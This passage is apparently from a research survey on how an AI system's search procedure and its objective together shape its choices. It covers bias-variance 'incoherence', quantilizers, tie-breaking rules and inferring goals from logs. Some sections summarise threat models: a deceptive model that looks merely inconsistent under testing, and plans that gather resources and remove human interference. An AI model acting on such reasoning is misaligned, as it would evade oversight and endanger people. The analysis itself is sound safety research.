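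Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not all have been judging the same thing. He also suggested that people may call an agent incoherent when they don't understand its plan. A crow, for example, may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people can explain fewer of its actions.

Even if the theory is right, a less coherent agent can be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein estimates an agent's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. An agent with 10 units of capability that uses 90 per cent of them coherently has an effective capability of 9, while one with 100 units that uses half of them coherently has 50. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub therefore thinks it is more useful to ask how much influence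 a system has on its surroundings.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. The team, which includes Sohl-Dickstein, generally ran each model at least 30 times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The team's main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance as a share of total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means all its error comes from inconsistency.

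On SWE-Bench Verified, the set of software problems used in the agent studies above, the team recorded 1 for each automated test that a model's code passed and 0 for each that it failed. If a model passes a test in a fraction p of its runs, then

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

Dividing variance by error leaves p, so error-incoherence on a single test is just the pass rate. For several tests, one adds up the variances and the errors before dividing. Here are three imaginary agents that each face two tests:

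| Agent | Pass rate on test 1 | Pass rate on test 2 | Average error | Average bias² | Average variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Y | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Z | 90% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

X and Y have the same average score, but only Y's results depend on luck. Measuring pass^k would also reveal this difference. Z fails least often and has less variance than Y, but it has the highest error-incoherence of the three.

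### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which are now well behind the leading models. Besides the software problems, the tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On one disconnection question, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, though the team chose this example for its unusually high variance.

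Across these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Difficulty could explain this, because models reason for longer about harder questions. To check, the team split the answers to each science question at their median reasoning length. Answers with longer reasoning were about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning but considerably less consistent. Splitting the software runs by number of actions showed the same pattern.

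This does not mean that extra reasoning makes a model inconsistent. When the team gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. A run may be long because something has already gone wrong in it. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a long argument can make more answer choices look plausible than a short one can, so long answers would vary more no matter who wrote them.

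On easy general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less consistent, although this trend was noisy. Total error fell with model size in both cases, and the length of the reasoning predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

The team also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The variance in this experiment came from different starting points, because the networks generated their steps without randomness.

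In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown. They are more worried about wrong goals that developers train in by mistake. If the training objective is wrong, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink.

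### What the split can hide

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objected that the share of a model's error that comes from variance is a poor guide to danger. By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one millionth would be almost perfectly "incoherent" despite making hardly any errors, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would be perfectly coherent.

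In replies to RobertM, members of the team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that parts of their blog post had overstated the implications. They revised the post but defended the measure. They argued that if a model has high variance and low bias, any unintended goal it pursues is less likely to be the same from one run to the next, which is safer than every copy working towards the same wrong outcome.

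That reassurance depends on the tests revealing the unintended goal. RobertM points out that a deceptive model could seem friendly and merely inconsistent while researchers measure it. The team replied that such deception counts as bias, since the model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But the bias would appear in the measurements only if the tests included a situation in which the model acted on its hidden goal.

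Varied behaviour can also be skilful. A commenter in the same discussion noted that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random. The best rock-paper-scissors player, for example, would look inconsistent from one round to the next.

Pass-or-fail scores also don't show whether an agent fails in the same way each time. Suppose an agent completes a task properly in 70 per cent of runs and deletes the same important file in the other 30 per cent. Its error-incoherence is 70 per cent, although every failure is identical. High variance is therefore compatible with a harmful goal that the agent pursues only sometimes. An agent can also fail consistently while having the right goal. GPT-5.6-Sol never bought the best product in the 88-page catalogue when sales techniques steered it, so its error-incoherence there is zero if only the best product counts as a success. Yet its control runs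 suggest that it failed because it stopped early, not because it preferred worse products. High bias is therefore compatible with the right goal and a poor search.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes two changes that would help show why an agent fails. If the agent has lost track of something it read much earlier, repeating the information just before the decision should correct its behaviour. If it never looked for the information, an explicit chance to ask for more should help. Failures that remain after both changes would be better evidence that the agent's values are at fault. The post predicts that few would remain but does not report the experiment.

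*From drift to hot mess failures* accepts much of the criticism but argues that inconsistency still matters for agents because it gets worse over long chains of actions. The team's data support this narrower claim best.

### Are most successful plans dangerous?

Rob Bensinger starts from the opposite assumption, that the system succeeds. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he asks readers to imagine drawing a random plan, weighted by length, from all the plans anyone could write down. They know only that carrying it out would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (a computer simulation of an entire brain). He thinks carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone.

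He argues that a task this hard usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering as many resources as possible and removing potential threats. People depend on resources that the plan could use for something else, and they could interfere, for example by building a rival AI. The danger therefore comes from the plans themselves, even if the system that produces them doesn't hate anyone and isn't self-aware.

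If Bensinger is right, an observer could predict disaster without predicting any of the steps that lead to it. He quotes a comment by Jack Rabuck that many paths may converge on one simple end.

But Bensinger claims only that the vast majority of successful plans are dangerous, so the search could still make a difference. Suppose 1,000 plans would succeed, of which 990 are harmful and 10 are harmless. A search that picks among them at random chooses a harmful plan 99 per cent of the time. If the search is 1,000 times as likely to pick any given harmless plan as any given harmful one, the chance of harm is

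990 / (990 + 10 × 1,000) = 9%

The main reply to Bensinger is that real systems do have strong preferences of this kind. A language model learns from human writing, so its plans tend to resemble the plans people would make. In *Counting arguments and AI*, segyges argues more generally against counting possibilities, using an example from biology. Most things that work resemble other things that work, because evolution reuses and modifies existing parts. Hands and feet have basically the same bones in slightly different arrangements, and the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96 per cent similar. Counting every conceivable organism would miss these similarities. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of Bensinger's post similarly argues that neural network training favours simple solutions rather than drawing at random from everything that fits the data.

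Bensinger anticipated the point about human writing and replied that a system can model people without being like a person, just as a weather model need not be a cloud. Training a system to imitate people, he says, might produce a complicated and alien process that happens to be good at imitation. He grants that GPT-like systems may never be able to invent whole-brain emulation, and that "randomly sampled plans" does not describe machine learning systems particularly well.

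His comparison shows that human-like output does not require a human-like mind. But just as a good weather model predicts realistic clouds, a good imitator will usually produce human-like plans for tasks that people often write about. His argument is stronger for tasks that nobody has completed, since there is no successful human plan to imitate. Developers would probably need rewards or a large search to find a plan that works.

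Rewards can wear away a preference for human-like plans. Under the training objective given earlier, the odds between two plans after training are

final odds = original odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. In the example above, each harmless plan starts out 1,000 times as likely as each harmful one. If all successful plans earn the same reward, training leaves that advantage intact. If harmful plans earn 3β more, the chance of choosing one rises from 9 to 67 per cent. If they earn 6.9β more, the advantage disappears and the chance is back to about 99 per cent.

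Bensinger claims that seizing resources makes success more likely, which is a reason to expect harmful plans to score higher than harmless ones. Developers could make harmful plans score lower by penalising them, provided they could recognise them. So the dispute depends more on the difference in score between harmful and harmless plans than on how many successful plans are harmful, and neither side has measured that difference.

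### Tendencies that survive a change of search

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, looked for tendencies that do not depend on one method of choosing. In their simplest example, from Pac-Man, a ghost kills the player if he goes left, but he can get a cherry or an apple if he goes right. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A player who maximises value survives in the four where a fruit has the highest value and dies in the two where death does.

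They generalise this with a property called retargetability. Suppose a decision procedure has settings, such as the values of the outcomes, and A and B are two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if rearranging its settings can switch its choice from A to B. Their theorem covers cases where every setting that favours A has n rearrangements that favour B, and no two of these rearranged settings are the same. Within any group of settings that are rearrangements of one another,

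number of settings that favour B ≥ n × number of settings that favour A

The proof works by counting. Each setting that favours A comes with n settings of its own that favour B. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

The proof does not require the agent to maximise anything. A player who picks one of the three outcomes at random is also more likely to end up with fruit than to die. Turner's website, TurnTrout, lists other cases, including satisficers and policies from some reinforcement learning algorithms.

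For satisficers, however, the result can depend on the order of the search. Suppose Pac-Man considers the outcomes in a fixed order and takes the first one worth at least 5:

| How Pac-Man chooses | Cases out of six in which he dies |
|---|---|
| Takes the outcome with the highest value | 2 |
| Takes the first acceptable outcome, considering death last | 0 |
| Takes the first acceptable outcome, considering death second | 2 |
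| Takes the first acceptable outcome, considering death first | 4 |
| Always goes to the ghost | 6 |

When the agent considers death first, it dies in most cases. This does not contradict the theorem, because that procedure is not retargetable from death to fruit in the way the theorem requires. A satisficer that picks at random among the acceptable outcomes is retargetable, and is never more likely to die than to get fruit. The tendency to stay alive therefore persists under many changes to the search procedure, but not all.

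The prediction also depends on whether the settings assign values to actions or to later outcomes. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible first actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If the settings assign a value to each action, most of them favour doing something other than climbing down. If they instead assign values to later outcomes, and climbing down is the only way to survive, most of them favour climbing down, because a living player can reach many more outcomes than a dead one.

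The theorem is also limited because it counts settings without giving the probability that a developer will choose any of them. Someone who wanted Pac-Man to die could use one of the two cases in which death has the highest value. Developers choose rewards for a purpose, so a tendency across most possible rewards may not hold for the ones they use.

"Power" in this work also means little more than keeping options open, as by staying alive in Pac-Man, which is far from taking control away from humanity. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad questions whether such theorems support predictions of an existential catastrophe. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not prove that anyone will build such an AI. They call it speculation that changing a reward would change a trained agent's internal goals. They also do not yet see how to apply the theorem to some partially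 observable environments with infinitely many states.

They do expect retargetability to increase with ability. DQN, an early reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so rewarding it for treasure elsewhere can't affect where it goes. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better, so changing the reward can probably send it to many more places. In cases like this, a stronger search gives the objective more influence over behaviour.

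### Does the goal become a better guide as search improves?

For options that differ in quality, it should. Suppose a program compares two options by estimating each one's score n times and averaging the results. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, and one option is truly better by d. The chance of choosing the worse option is

P = Φ(−d√n / (σ√2))

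where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z.

| True difference between the options | 1 estimate each | 100 estimates each | 10,000 estimates each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to σ | 24% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| One tenth of σ | 47% | 24% | almost 0% |
| None (a tie) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row the two options are equally good, so the figure is the chance of choosing a particular one. With enough searching, the choice becomes predictable even if one option is only slightly better, but not if the two are tied.

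More searching also cannot correct an error that all the estimates share. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini to the same science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but the bias stayed the same. They add that averaging is often impractical for agents, which cannot undo their actions and try again.

Results from stronger systems are consistent with this. Leela made fewer endgame mistakes when it used a stronger network, and GPT-5.6-Sol shopped better when it reasoned more. An observer could also have predicted GPT-6-Astra's consistent success on the solvable engineering problems, but not the details of its designs for problems with several correct solutions.

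Ties may become more common as systems improve, because a more capable agent has more options. Larger kidney pools, for instance, had far more groups of patients tied for the most transplants. An agent that can contact a thousand suppliers instead of ten may find many more offers that meet a request equally well, unless the request also becomes more detailed.

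## How can a specification settle what the objective leaves open?

A specification is the full description of what someone wants a system to do. More detail leaves fewer ties between outcomes, but no description can cover every way two outcomes might differ, so some choices will always be left to the search. Someone who orders a laptop, for example, won't mention the delivery van's route.

A specification only needs to settle the choices that matter to somebody. In the large kidney exchange pools, many of the tied plans gave kidneys to the same patients through different cycles. A rule for choosing among the sets of patients would settle who gets a kidney, and the solver could still choose the cycles.

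It is hard to know in advance who has a stake in what the objective leaves open. In the van example, parcel Q ended up at a stranger's address because the goal didn't include Q. A default can cover some cases that nobody foresaw. If the planner had to choose the plan with the fewest actions from those tied for best under the objective, Q would have stayed at the depot, because loading it takes an extra action. But this default would not protect Q if Q stood in front of parcel P and the plan with the fewest actions left Q out in the rain.

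### Ranking a second objective

"Cheapest, then fewest actions" is a lexicographic objective, which ranks several goals in strict order. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The solver finds the best value of the top-ranked objective, adds a constraint that holds this value fixed, then optimises the next objective, and so on down the list.

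A common shortcut is to add the objectives together and give the lower-ranked one a small weight. Suppose the driver choosing among routes B, C and D, which cost 11, 10 and 10, would also like to disturb as few households as possible. B disturbs none, C disturbs 300 and D disturbs 200. Strict ranking returns D. A weighted sum may not:

| Weight per household | B | C | D | Route returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
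| 0.001 | 11 | 10.3 | 10.2 | D |
| 0.001, after new housing raises C to 2,000 households and D to 1,500 | 11 | 12 | 11.5 | B |
| 0.000001, with the original households | 11 | 10.0003 | 10.0002 | C or D |

With the new housing, the weighted sum returns a route that costs more, although cost was supposed to come first. With the tiny weight, C and D differ by only 0.001 per cent, which is below Gurobi's default tolerance, so the solver may return either. Strict ranking returns D in all three cases.

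A weighted sum gives the same answers as strict ranking if the weights are far enough apart. However, *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) notes that the weights in earlier results depend on the limits in each problem, so a weight that worked on last year's data may fail on this year's. Modest weights are sometimes enough. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) gave each objective only twice the weight of the next and still got the strictly ranked answer in every test problem it solved within the time limit. Leela's "moves left" bonus was also weighted, so it could outweigh a real difference in the chance of winning.

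Strict ranking needs no common scale for money and households, as *Multi-objective Optimization* (2023) points out, but it may require many separate solves and extra constraints. It is also rigid, because a route that costs one cent less wins even if it disturbs a thousand more households. The designer can let the cost rise by, say, 1 per cent before optimising the second objective, but then somebody has to choose that percentage.

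Ties may also remain after every criterion on the list has been applied. *Application of tropical optimization for solving multicriteria problems of pairwise comparisons* (2022) describes a procedure that can end with a set of solutions instead of one. In the larger kidney pools, secondary criteria still left thousands of plans tied.

### Rules with only one answer

Some rules leave no ties because of how they are built. One example comes from package managers, which install the software packages a program depends on. A developer lists the packages a program needs, and each package lists its own needs. *Minimal Version Selection Revisited* (2024) explains that each entry in such a list specifies a set of acceptable versions rather than a single one, so the package manager has to choose.

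Suppose a program needs packages A and B, each with versions 1 and 2. A2 works only with B1, and B2 works only with A1. A package manager that picks the newest compatible version of each package in turn installs A2 and B1 if it starts with A, or B2 and A1 if it starts with B. Both results meet every requirement, and neither is newer overall.

Choosing compatible versions can also be very slow. Russ Cox, a developer of the Go programming language, explained in *Version SAT* (2016) that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Package managers solve it "in wildly different ways", according to *Dependency Resolution Made Simple*. Many save the chosen versions in a lock file, which, like a fixed seed, makes the choice repeatable in later installations but doesn't record a reason for it.

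Cox's alternative for Go, minimal version selection, lets each package specify only the minimum version it needs of another. The manager follows these requirements from package to package and, for each package, installs the highest minimum it finds. If one package needs at least D 1.2 and another needs at least D 1.3, the manager installs D 1.3, even if D 1.7 exists. The highest minimum is the same in whatever order the manager reads the requirements, so the search order cannot affect the result. *Go under the hood* adds that the same requirements give the same versions a year later, without a lock file. By contrast, Sourcegraph's *Resolve Go dependencies with minimal version selection* notes that npm, the package manager for JavaScript, prefers the latest version, so a new release can change what it installs.

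Developers get this certainty by giving up some kinds of version requirement. If D 1.3 breaks a package, the package's author cannot ask for "anything below 1.3". Bug fixes in D 1.7 also don't reach users until somebody raises the minimum required version. Go still included the method in August 2026, according to pkg.go.dev's *mvs* (2026), which adds that the algorithm is not meant to be specific to Go.

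Zakaria (2026) made a similar trade in a tool that groups software versions that can come from the same revision of a package collection. Some versions had appeared in two separate stretches of revisions. Allowing the tool to use either stretch made the problem as hard as vertex cover, the general form of the depot problem described earlier. Zakaria therefore defined each request to mean the newest stretch, which let a simple greedy method find the optimal grouping. The tool still sometimes groups versions by taking one from an earlier revision than the last that contained it, and its dependencies may differ there.

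A rule can also produce a unique answer for no good reason. Alphabetical order would settle a school's choice among tied applicants, but it would favour the same surnames every year.

### Declaring a lottery

When there is no good reason to prefer one option over another, a declared lottery can at least give each one a known chance. Kidney programmes can compute a fair lottery over whole plans or simply shuffle the solver's inputs. For language model agents, it is harder to tell which options are tied.

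*BiasBusters* uses a small model, Qwen3-14B, to list the tools that can do a job, and then picks one of the listed tools at random. The model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it left out 11 per cent of the suitable ones. When exactly two tools were suitable, it listed both for only 54 per cent of queries and just one for nearly all the rest. If it always left out the same tool, that tool would be picked for 27 per cent of these queries instead of half.

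Shuffling the list is simpler, but it only removes the effect of position and leaves each model's preference for particular tools. *BiasBusters* also measured what share of a model's choices would have to change for them to be spread evenly. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, this was 50 per cent across positions and 25 per cent across tools. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 31 per cent across positions and 37 per cent across tools.

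Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found such preferences in 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. They showed each list of results in every rotation to cancel out the effect of position. They then compared pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only the cases where the model selected just one of the two. When the worse item came from a website the model favoured and the better one from a website it avoided, the model typically selected the worse item 68 per cent of the time. When the websites were reversed, it selected the worse item about 2 per cent of the time.

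Hiding web addresses and website names weakened the preference, so a designer can withhold details that should not affect a choice. However, the agent may also learn something useful from a website's name, such as how easy it is to return a product.

Shuffling the order of offers can be fair to sellers and still be bad for buyers. Suppose an agent always takes the first offer, and two restaurants sell suitable meals for $9 and $13. If the order is fixed, one restaurant gets every sale. Shuffling gives each restaurant half the sales, but the customer pays $11 on average when a $9 meal was available. *A Cue's Hidden Price* makes the related point that an agent that always picks the first product will choose each of two products equally often if their order is balanced. Equal shares therefore don't show that the agent is indifferent. The agent should compare the offers before it resorts to a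 lottery.

A lottery also fails if someone can repeat the draw until they like the result. An option with a one-in-three chance in each draw has an 87 per cent chance of coming up at least once in five draws. The organiser should therefore announce the method, the number of draws and the source of the seed beforehand.

### Rules for the search itself

A specification can also state how to search, for example by requiring an agent to collect several quotes before buying. Suppose again that each seller's price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $8 and $16, and each quote costs 25 cents to obtain. The lowest of n quotes averages 8 + 8/(n + 1) dollars:

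| Rule | Average price | Average cost of quotes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first quote | $12.00 | $0.25 | $12.25 |
| Collect three and take the lowest | $10.00 | $0.75 | $10.75 |
| Collect five and take the lowest | $9.33 | $1.25 | $10.58 |
| Collect ten and take the lowest | $8.73 | $2.50 | $11.23 |
| Accept the first quote of $10 or less | $9.00 | $1.00 | $10.00 |

Five quotes is the best fixed number, but the threshold does better because it lets a buyer stop early after a low quote. But setting the threshold depends on knowing the range of prices. If prices actually run from $12 to $20, an agent with a $10 threshold never buys anything, while one that collects five quotes pays $13.33 on average. A fixed number is also easier to check in a log.

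An agent required to get five quotes can meet that quota and still search badly, for example by getting all five from sponsored sellers on the first page. The specification may therefore need to define which sellers the agent must consider, or require the agent to sort the whole catalogue by price first.

A specification can also define when the agent should ask a person. Suppose two flights cost the same, but one leaves at 6 a.m. and the other at noon. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the traveller has a preference worth $60, tossing a coin loses 0.3 × $60 × ½, or $9, on average, so a question that takes $2 worth of the traveller's time is worthwhile. If the preference would be worth only $5, the average loss is 75 cents and the agent should choose without asking.

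Another option is to have the scaffold collect all the offers and show them to the model together. No offer would then arrive first, which would remove the advantage that Bansal and colleagues found for the fastest seller. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) provides some support for this approach. Xiao and Yu asked ten models questions about invented people and events, with some documents supporting a wrong answer. Putting such a document first in the search results made nine of the models give the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the prompt contained all the evidence from the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The models also saw full documents instead of short excerpts in that condition, which may explain part of the difference.

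### Do agents follow written rules?

A designer can write any of these rules into an agent's prompt, but the agent may not follow them. Besbes and colleagues' standard prompt told shopping agents to examine the whole page and explain how each product compared, yet a product's position still affected their choices, even when the prompt also told them to ignore position. Adding an instruction to prioritise price worked better, making the agents much more sensitive to price, although position still had some effect.

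Song and colleagues found something similar when they gave five models pairs of equally suitable products with no price shown. Telling the models that a product's web address had nothing to do with its price changed how often they chose the favoured retailer by at most 1.3 percentage points. Telling them that the other retailer was usually cheap made them choose the favoured one less often, by 7.4 to 22.5 points. But the designer has to know about the bias beforehand to write that instruction, and its claim about prices may be false. Showing the same price for both products also weakened the preference, by 2.8 to 28.3 points, and required no claim about the retailers.

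Rules about when to stop seem to work better in code than in a prompt. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tested a rule that an agent must answer after judging five search results in a row useless. When the rule was only in the prompt, just two of four openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, partly followed it. When the scaffold enforced the rule by removing every action except answering, every model got more questions right in cases where its search tool had failed.

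The potential gain was large for Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions. On its own, it answered only one of these questions at that point, but it got 114 right when the scaffold made it answer. Several models did at least as well overall when the prompt stated the search budget as they did under the enforced rule. But doubling that budget roughly doubled their searches on a failed tool without improving their answers.

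Li and colleagues compared a prompt with a scaffold for the whole buying process. In their smaller shop, with all eight sales techniques active, GPT-5.6-Terra bought the best product in 11.7 per cent of runs. The prompt to search broadly and check before buying raised this to 30 per cent, while the scaffold, with the checking tool and fixed statement of requirements described earlier, raised it to 66.7 per cent. The agent had to show that it had searched the full range by quoting the total number of products or the complete list of pages from the website. It could not get approval if a fact that could affect the choice was missing.

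How well the scaffold works still depends on the model's ability. With the same system, Qwen3.5-27B bought the best product in only 4.2 per cent of runs, which rose to 22.9 per cent after training on examples of the procedure.

Research agents also tend to stop too soon. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), a one-paragraph instruction to borrow ideas from other fields changed where an agent started, but it still stopped after one shallow pass. An external loop that rejected early stops made it continue, though in one run the extra search found nothing better than the starting point.

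An agent can follow a search instruction and still become less accurate. Xiao and Yu gave agents a wrong answer, presented as the user's guess, then told them to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. Accuracy rose by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next but fell by 10.5 for MiniMax M2.5, even though MiniMax opened evidence against the wrong answer more often than it had without the instruction. GLM-5 opened almost the same amount of this evidence as before. These tests were exploratory, but they suggest that designers should measure the quality of an agent's final choices as well as whether it followed the steps.

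### Choosing the search distribution

The rules so far specify which option a system takes or how it searches for one. A designer can instead specify the probability that the system takes each option. Jessica Taylor proposed such a method, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her paper, gives the example of a system that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. The system's stated objective omits something the operators care about, and a stronger search for the highest score may make that omission more dangerous.

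A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution, such as the strategies that careful human traders use. It ranks these strategies by the stated objective and draws one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. If q is 1 per cent, each strategy in the top 1 per cent becomes 100 times as likely as before, and the rest are never drawn.

This limits the expected harm. Let p(a) be the base probability of action a, and c(a) its harm, which cannot be negative. Then

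expected harm = Σ over the top fraction of (p(a)/q) · c(a)

≤ (1/q) · Σ over all actions of p(a) · c(a)

= (expected harm of the base distribution) / q

The second line adds the harm of the excluded actions, which can only increase the total. The designer therefore doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. If one human strategy in 100,000 would cause a crash, a quantilizer with q at 1 per cent causes a crash in at most one draw in 1,000. A maximiser would cause a crash every time if such a strategy scored highest.

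Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. Its density, n · u^(n−1), is never greater than n, so the best of 100 samples has at most 100 times the base harm. In the earlier example, a flawed answer that appears once in 1,000 tries had a 9.5 per cent chance of being selected from 100 samples, just under the limit of 10 per cent. A quantilizer with q at 1 per cent has the same limit but selects slightly higher-scoring answers, with an average position of 0.995 instead of 0.99.

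The bound is useful only if the base distribution rarely produces harmful actions. To be 95 per cent confident that it does so less than once in 100,000 draws, someone would have to see about 300,000 draws without a harmful action. A language model that imitates careful traders may also make rare mistakes that the traders would not.

The bound is also limited to a single draw. If each decision has a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a crash, the chance of at least one crash over 100 independent decisions is 9.5 per cent. If an operator draws k strategies and keeps the one they prefer, the limit on expected harm becomes k times as high. The bound also doesn't cover harm from many systems acting together. A strategy may be harmless when one trader uses it but cause a crash when thousands of copies use it at once.

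The designer also has to choose q. Lowering it gives the stated objective more influence, but moves the system further from the base distribution and weakens the guarantee. The method is therefore least reassuring for tasks that people can hardly do at all. If one in a million human plans for whole-brain emulation would work, q has to be about one in a million before the quantilizer reliably picks a working plan, and the bound then allows a million times the harm expected from the base distribution.

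## How can an auditor tell a goal from an accident of search?

An auditor investigating an agent usually starts with a log of what it did. Suppose the log shows that a shopping agent saw a laptop for $900, then an equally good one for $700, and bought the $900 one. Two explanations fit:

- The agent wants a low price but buys the first acceptable laptop it sees.
- The agent compares all the laptops and wants a high price.

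Reversing the order of the laptops would separate these two explanations, because only an agent that wants a high price would still buy the $900 laptop. But the agent might instead compare all the laptops, want a low price, and always pick the worst option for that goal. It would then buy exactly what an agent that wants a high price would buy in every shop, so no purchase could tell them apart.

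That explanation sounds absurd, but nothing in the behaviour rules it out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They were studying how a machine might work out what people want by watching them. In their terms, a planner p turns a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, into a policy π, a complete rule for what to do:

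p(R) = π

Suppose a planner p produces the agent's policy π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R, so even an observer who knew what the agent would do in every situation couldn't rule out any goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior is often not the right one. Any goal and planner that reproduce a policy π must together contain about as much information as π, and some absurd pairs contain hardly any more. For example, the agent might have no preferences and follow π regardless, or it might value exactly the actions that π prescribes. A sensible explanation must also specify which actions were mistakes, so it will probably be longer. Another explanation of about the same length produces the same policy by combining the opposite goal with a planner that treats every goal as its opposite. This part of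 their argument is only partly formal, because the length of an explanation depends on the language it is written in.

They conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about the goal or the planner that cannot come from observation alone. People make such assumptions all the time and often agree about when somebody has acted irrationally.

An auditor of software can read part of the planner. The code shows an A* program's tie-breaking rule, or a language model agent's scaffold and decoding method. But much of the process that turns an instruction into a plan happens inside the model's network, which the auditor cannot read directly.

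### Assuming a planner with limited time

One useful assumption is that an agent tries to reach its goal but plans only a little way ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a method on this idea. Their imagined agent searches with a version of A* but stops after examining a random number of states. It carries out the partial plan it has found, then searches again from wherever it has ended up. During the search, it picks the next state s with probability

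P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s)/γ)

where f is A*'s estimate of the total cost and γ sets how erratic the search is. The observer's program keeps many guesses about the agent's goal and current plan, and gives more weight to those that predict what the agent does next.

This lets the program recognise a goal that the agent never reaches. In one maze, an agent has to collect keys to reach a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its first key on the nearest door without collecting the others it needs, and gets stuck. The program still infers that the agent's goal was the blue gem.

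An auditor's assumption about how an agent searches can greatly change the conclusion about its goal. Suppose an agent buys the lightest laptop on the first page of results, which is also the only one from a famous brand, although a lighter one is on the second page. Before the purchase, the auditor thought the agent was equally likely to want a light laptop or the famous brand. If the auditor assumes that an agent looking for a light laptop would stop after the first page only 1 per cent of the time, the chance that it wanted one falls to 0.01/1.01, or about 1 per cent. If the auditor assumes that it would stop there 80 per cent of the time, the chance is 0.8/1.8, or about 44 per cent.

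Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their method on four kinds of task, with both optimal and flawed behaviour. They compared it with an older approach that assumes the agent knows the best actions but sometimes slips. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of a run:

| Task | Number of possible goals | Limited planner | Best actions with slips | Best actions with slips, given the agent's path in advance |
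|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Collecting gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The older approach did no better than guessing on the gems and the servers, largely because its calculations failed to converge. When given the agent's path in advance, which a real observer wouldn't have, it did slightly better than the limited planner by this stage of the run. The new method's main advantage is therefore that it needs far less computation. On the gem task, it took about 3 seconds to start, compared with nearly an hour for the older approach.

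The new method was also closer to human judgement. Eight people guessed the goals behind ten runs, six of which were flawed or unsuccessful. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with the new method's and at 0.51 with the older approach's, even when the older approach was given the path.

The method can tolerate some errors in its assumptions. It identified real people's goals 79 per cent of the time on the gem task and 73 per cent on the block task. But with simulated agents on the block task, its accuracy fell from 87 to 43 per cent when the agents estimated the distance to the goal much more crudely than the method assumed. The agents' more random behaviour may have caused part of this fall.

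These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the program assumes a particular kind of planner and chooses from a list of at most 20 goals. The list for the gem task includes collecting each of three gems but not avoiding the blue one, so the possibilities exclude an agent that pursues the opposite of its goal.

### Changing the search, then the goal

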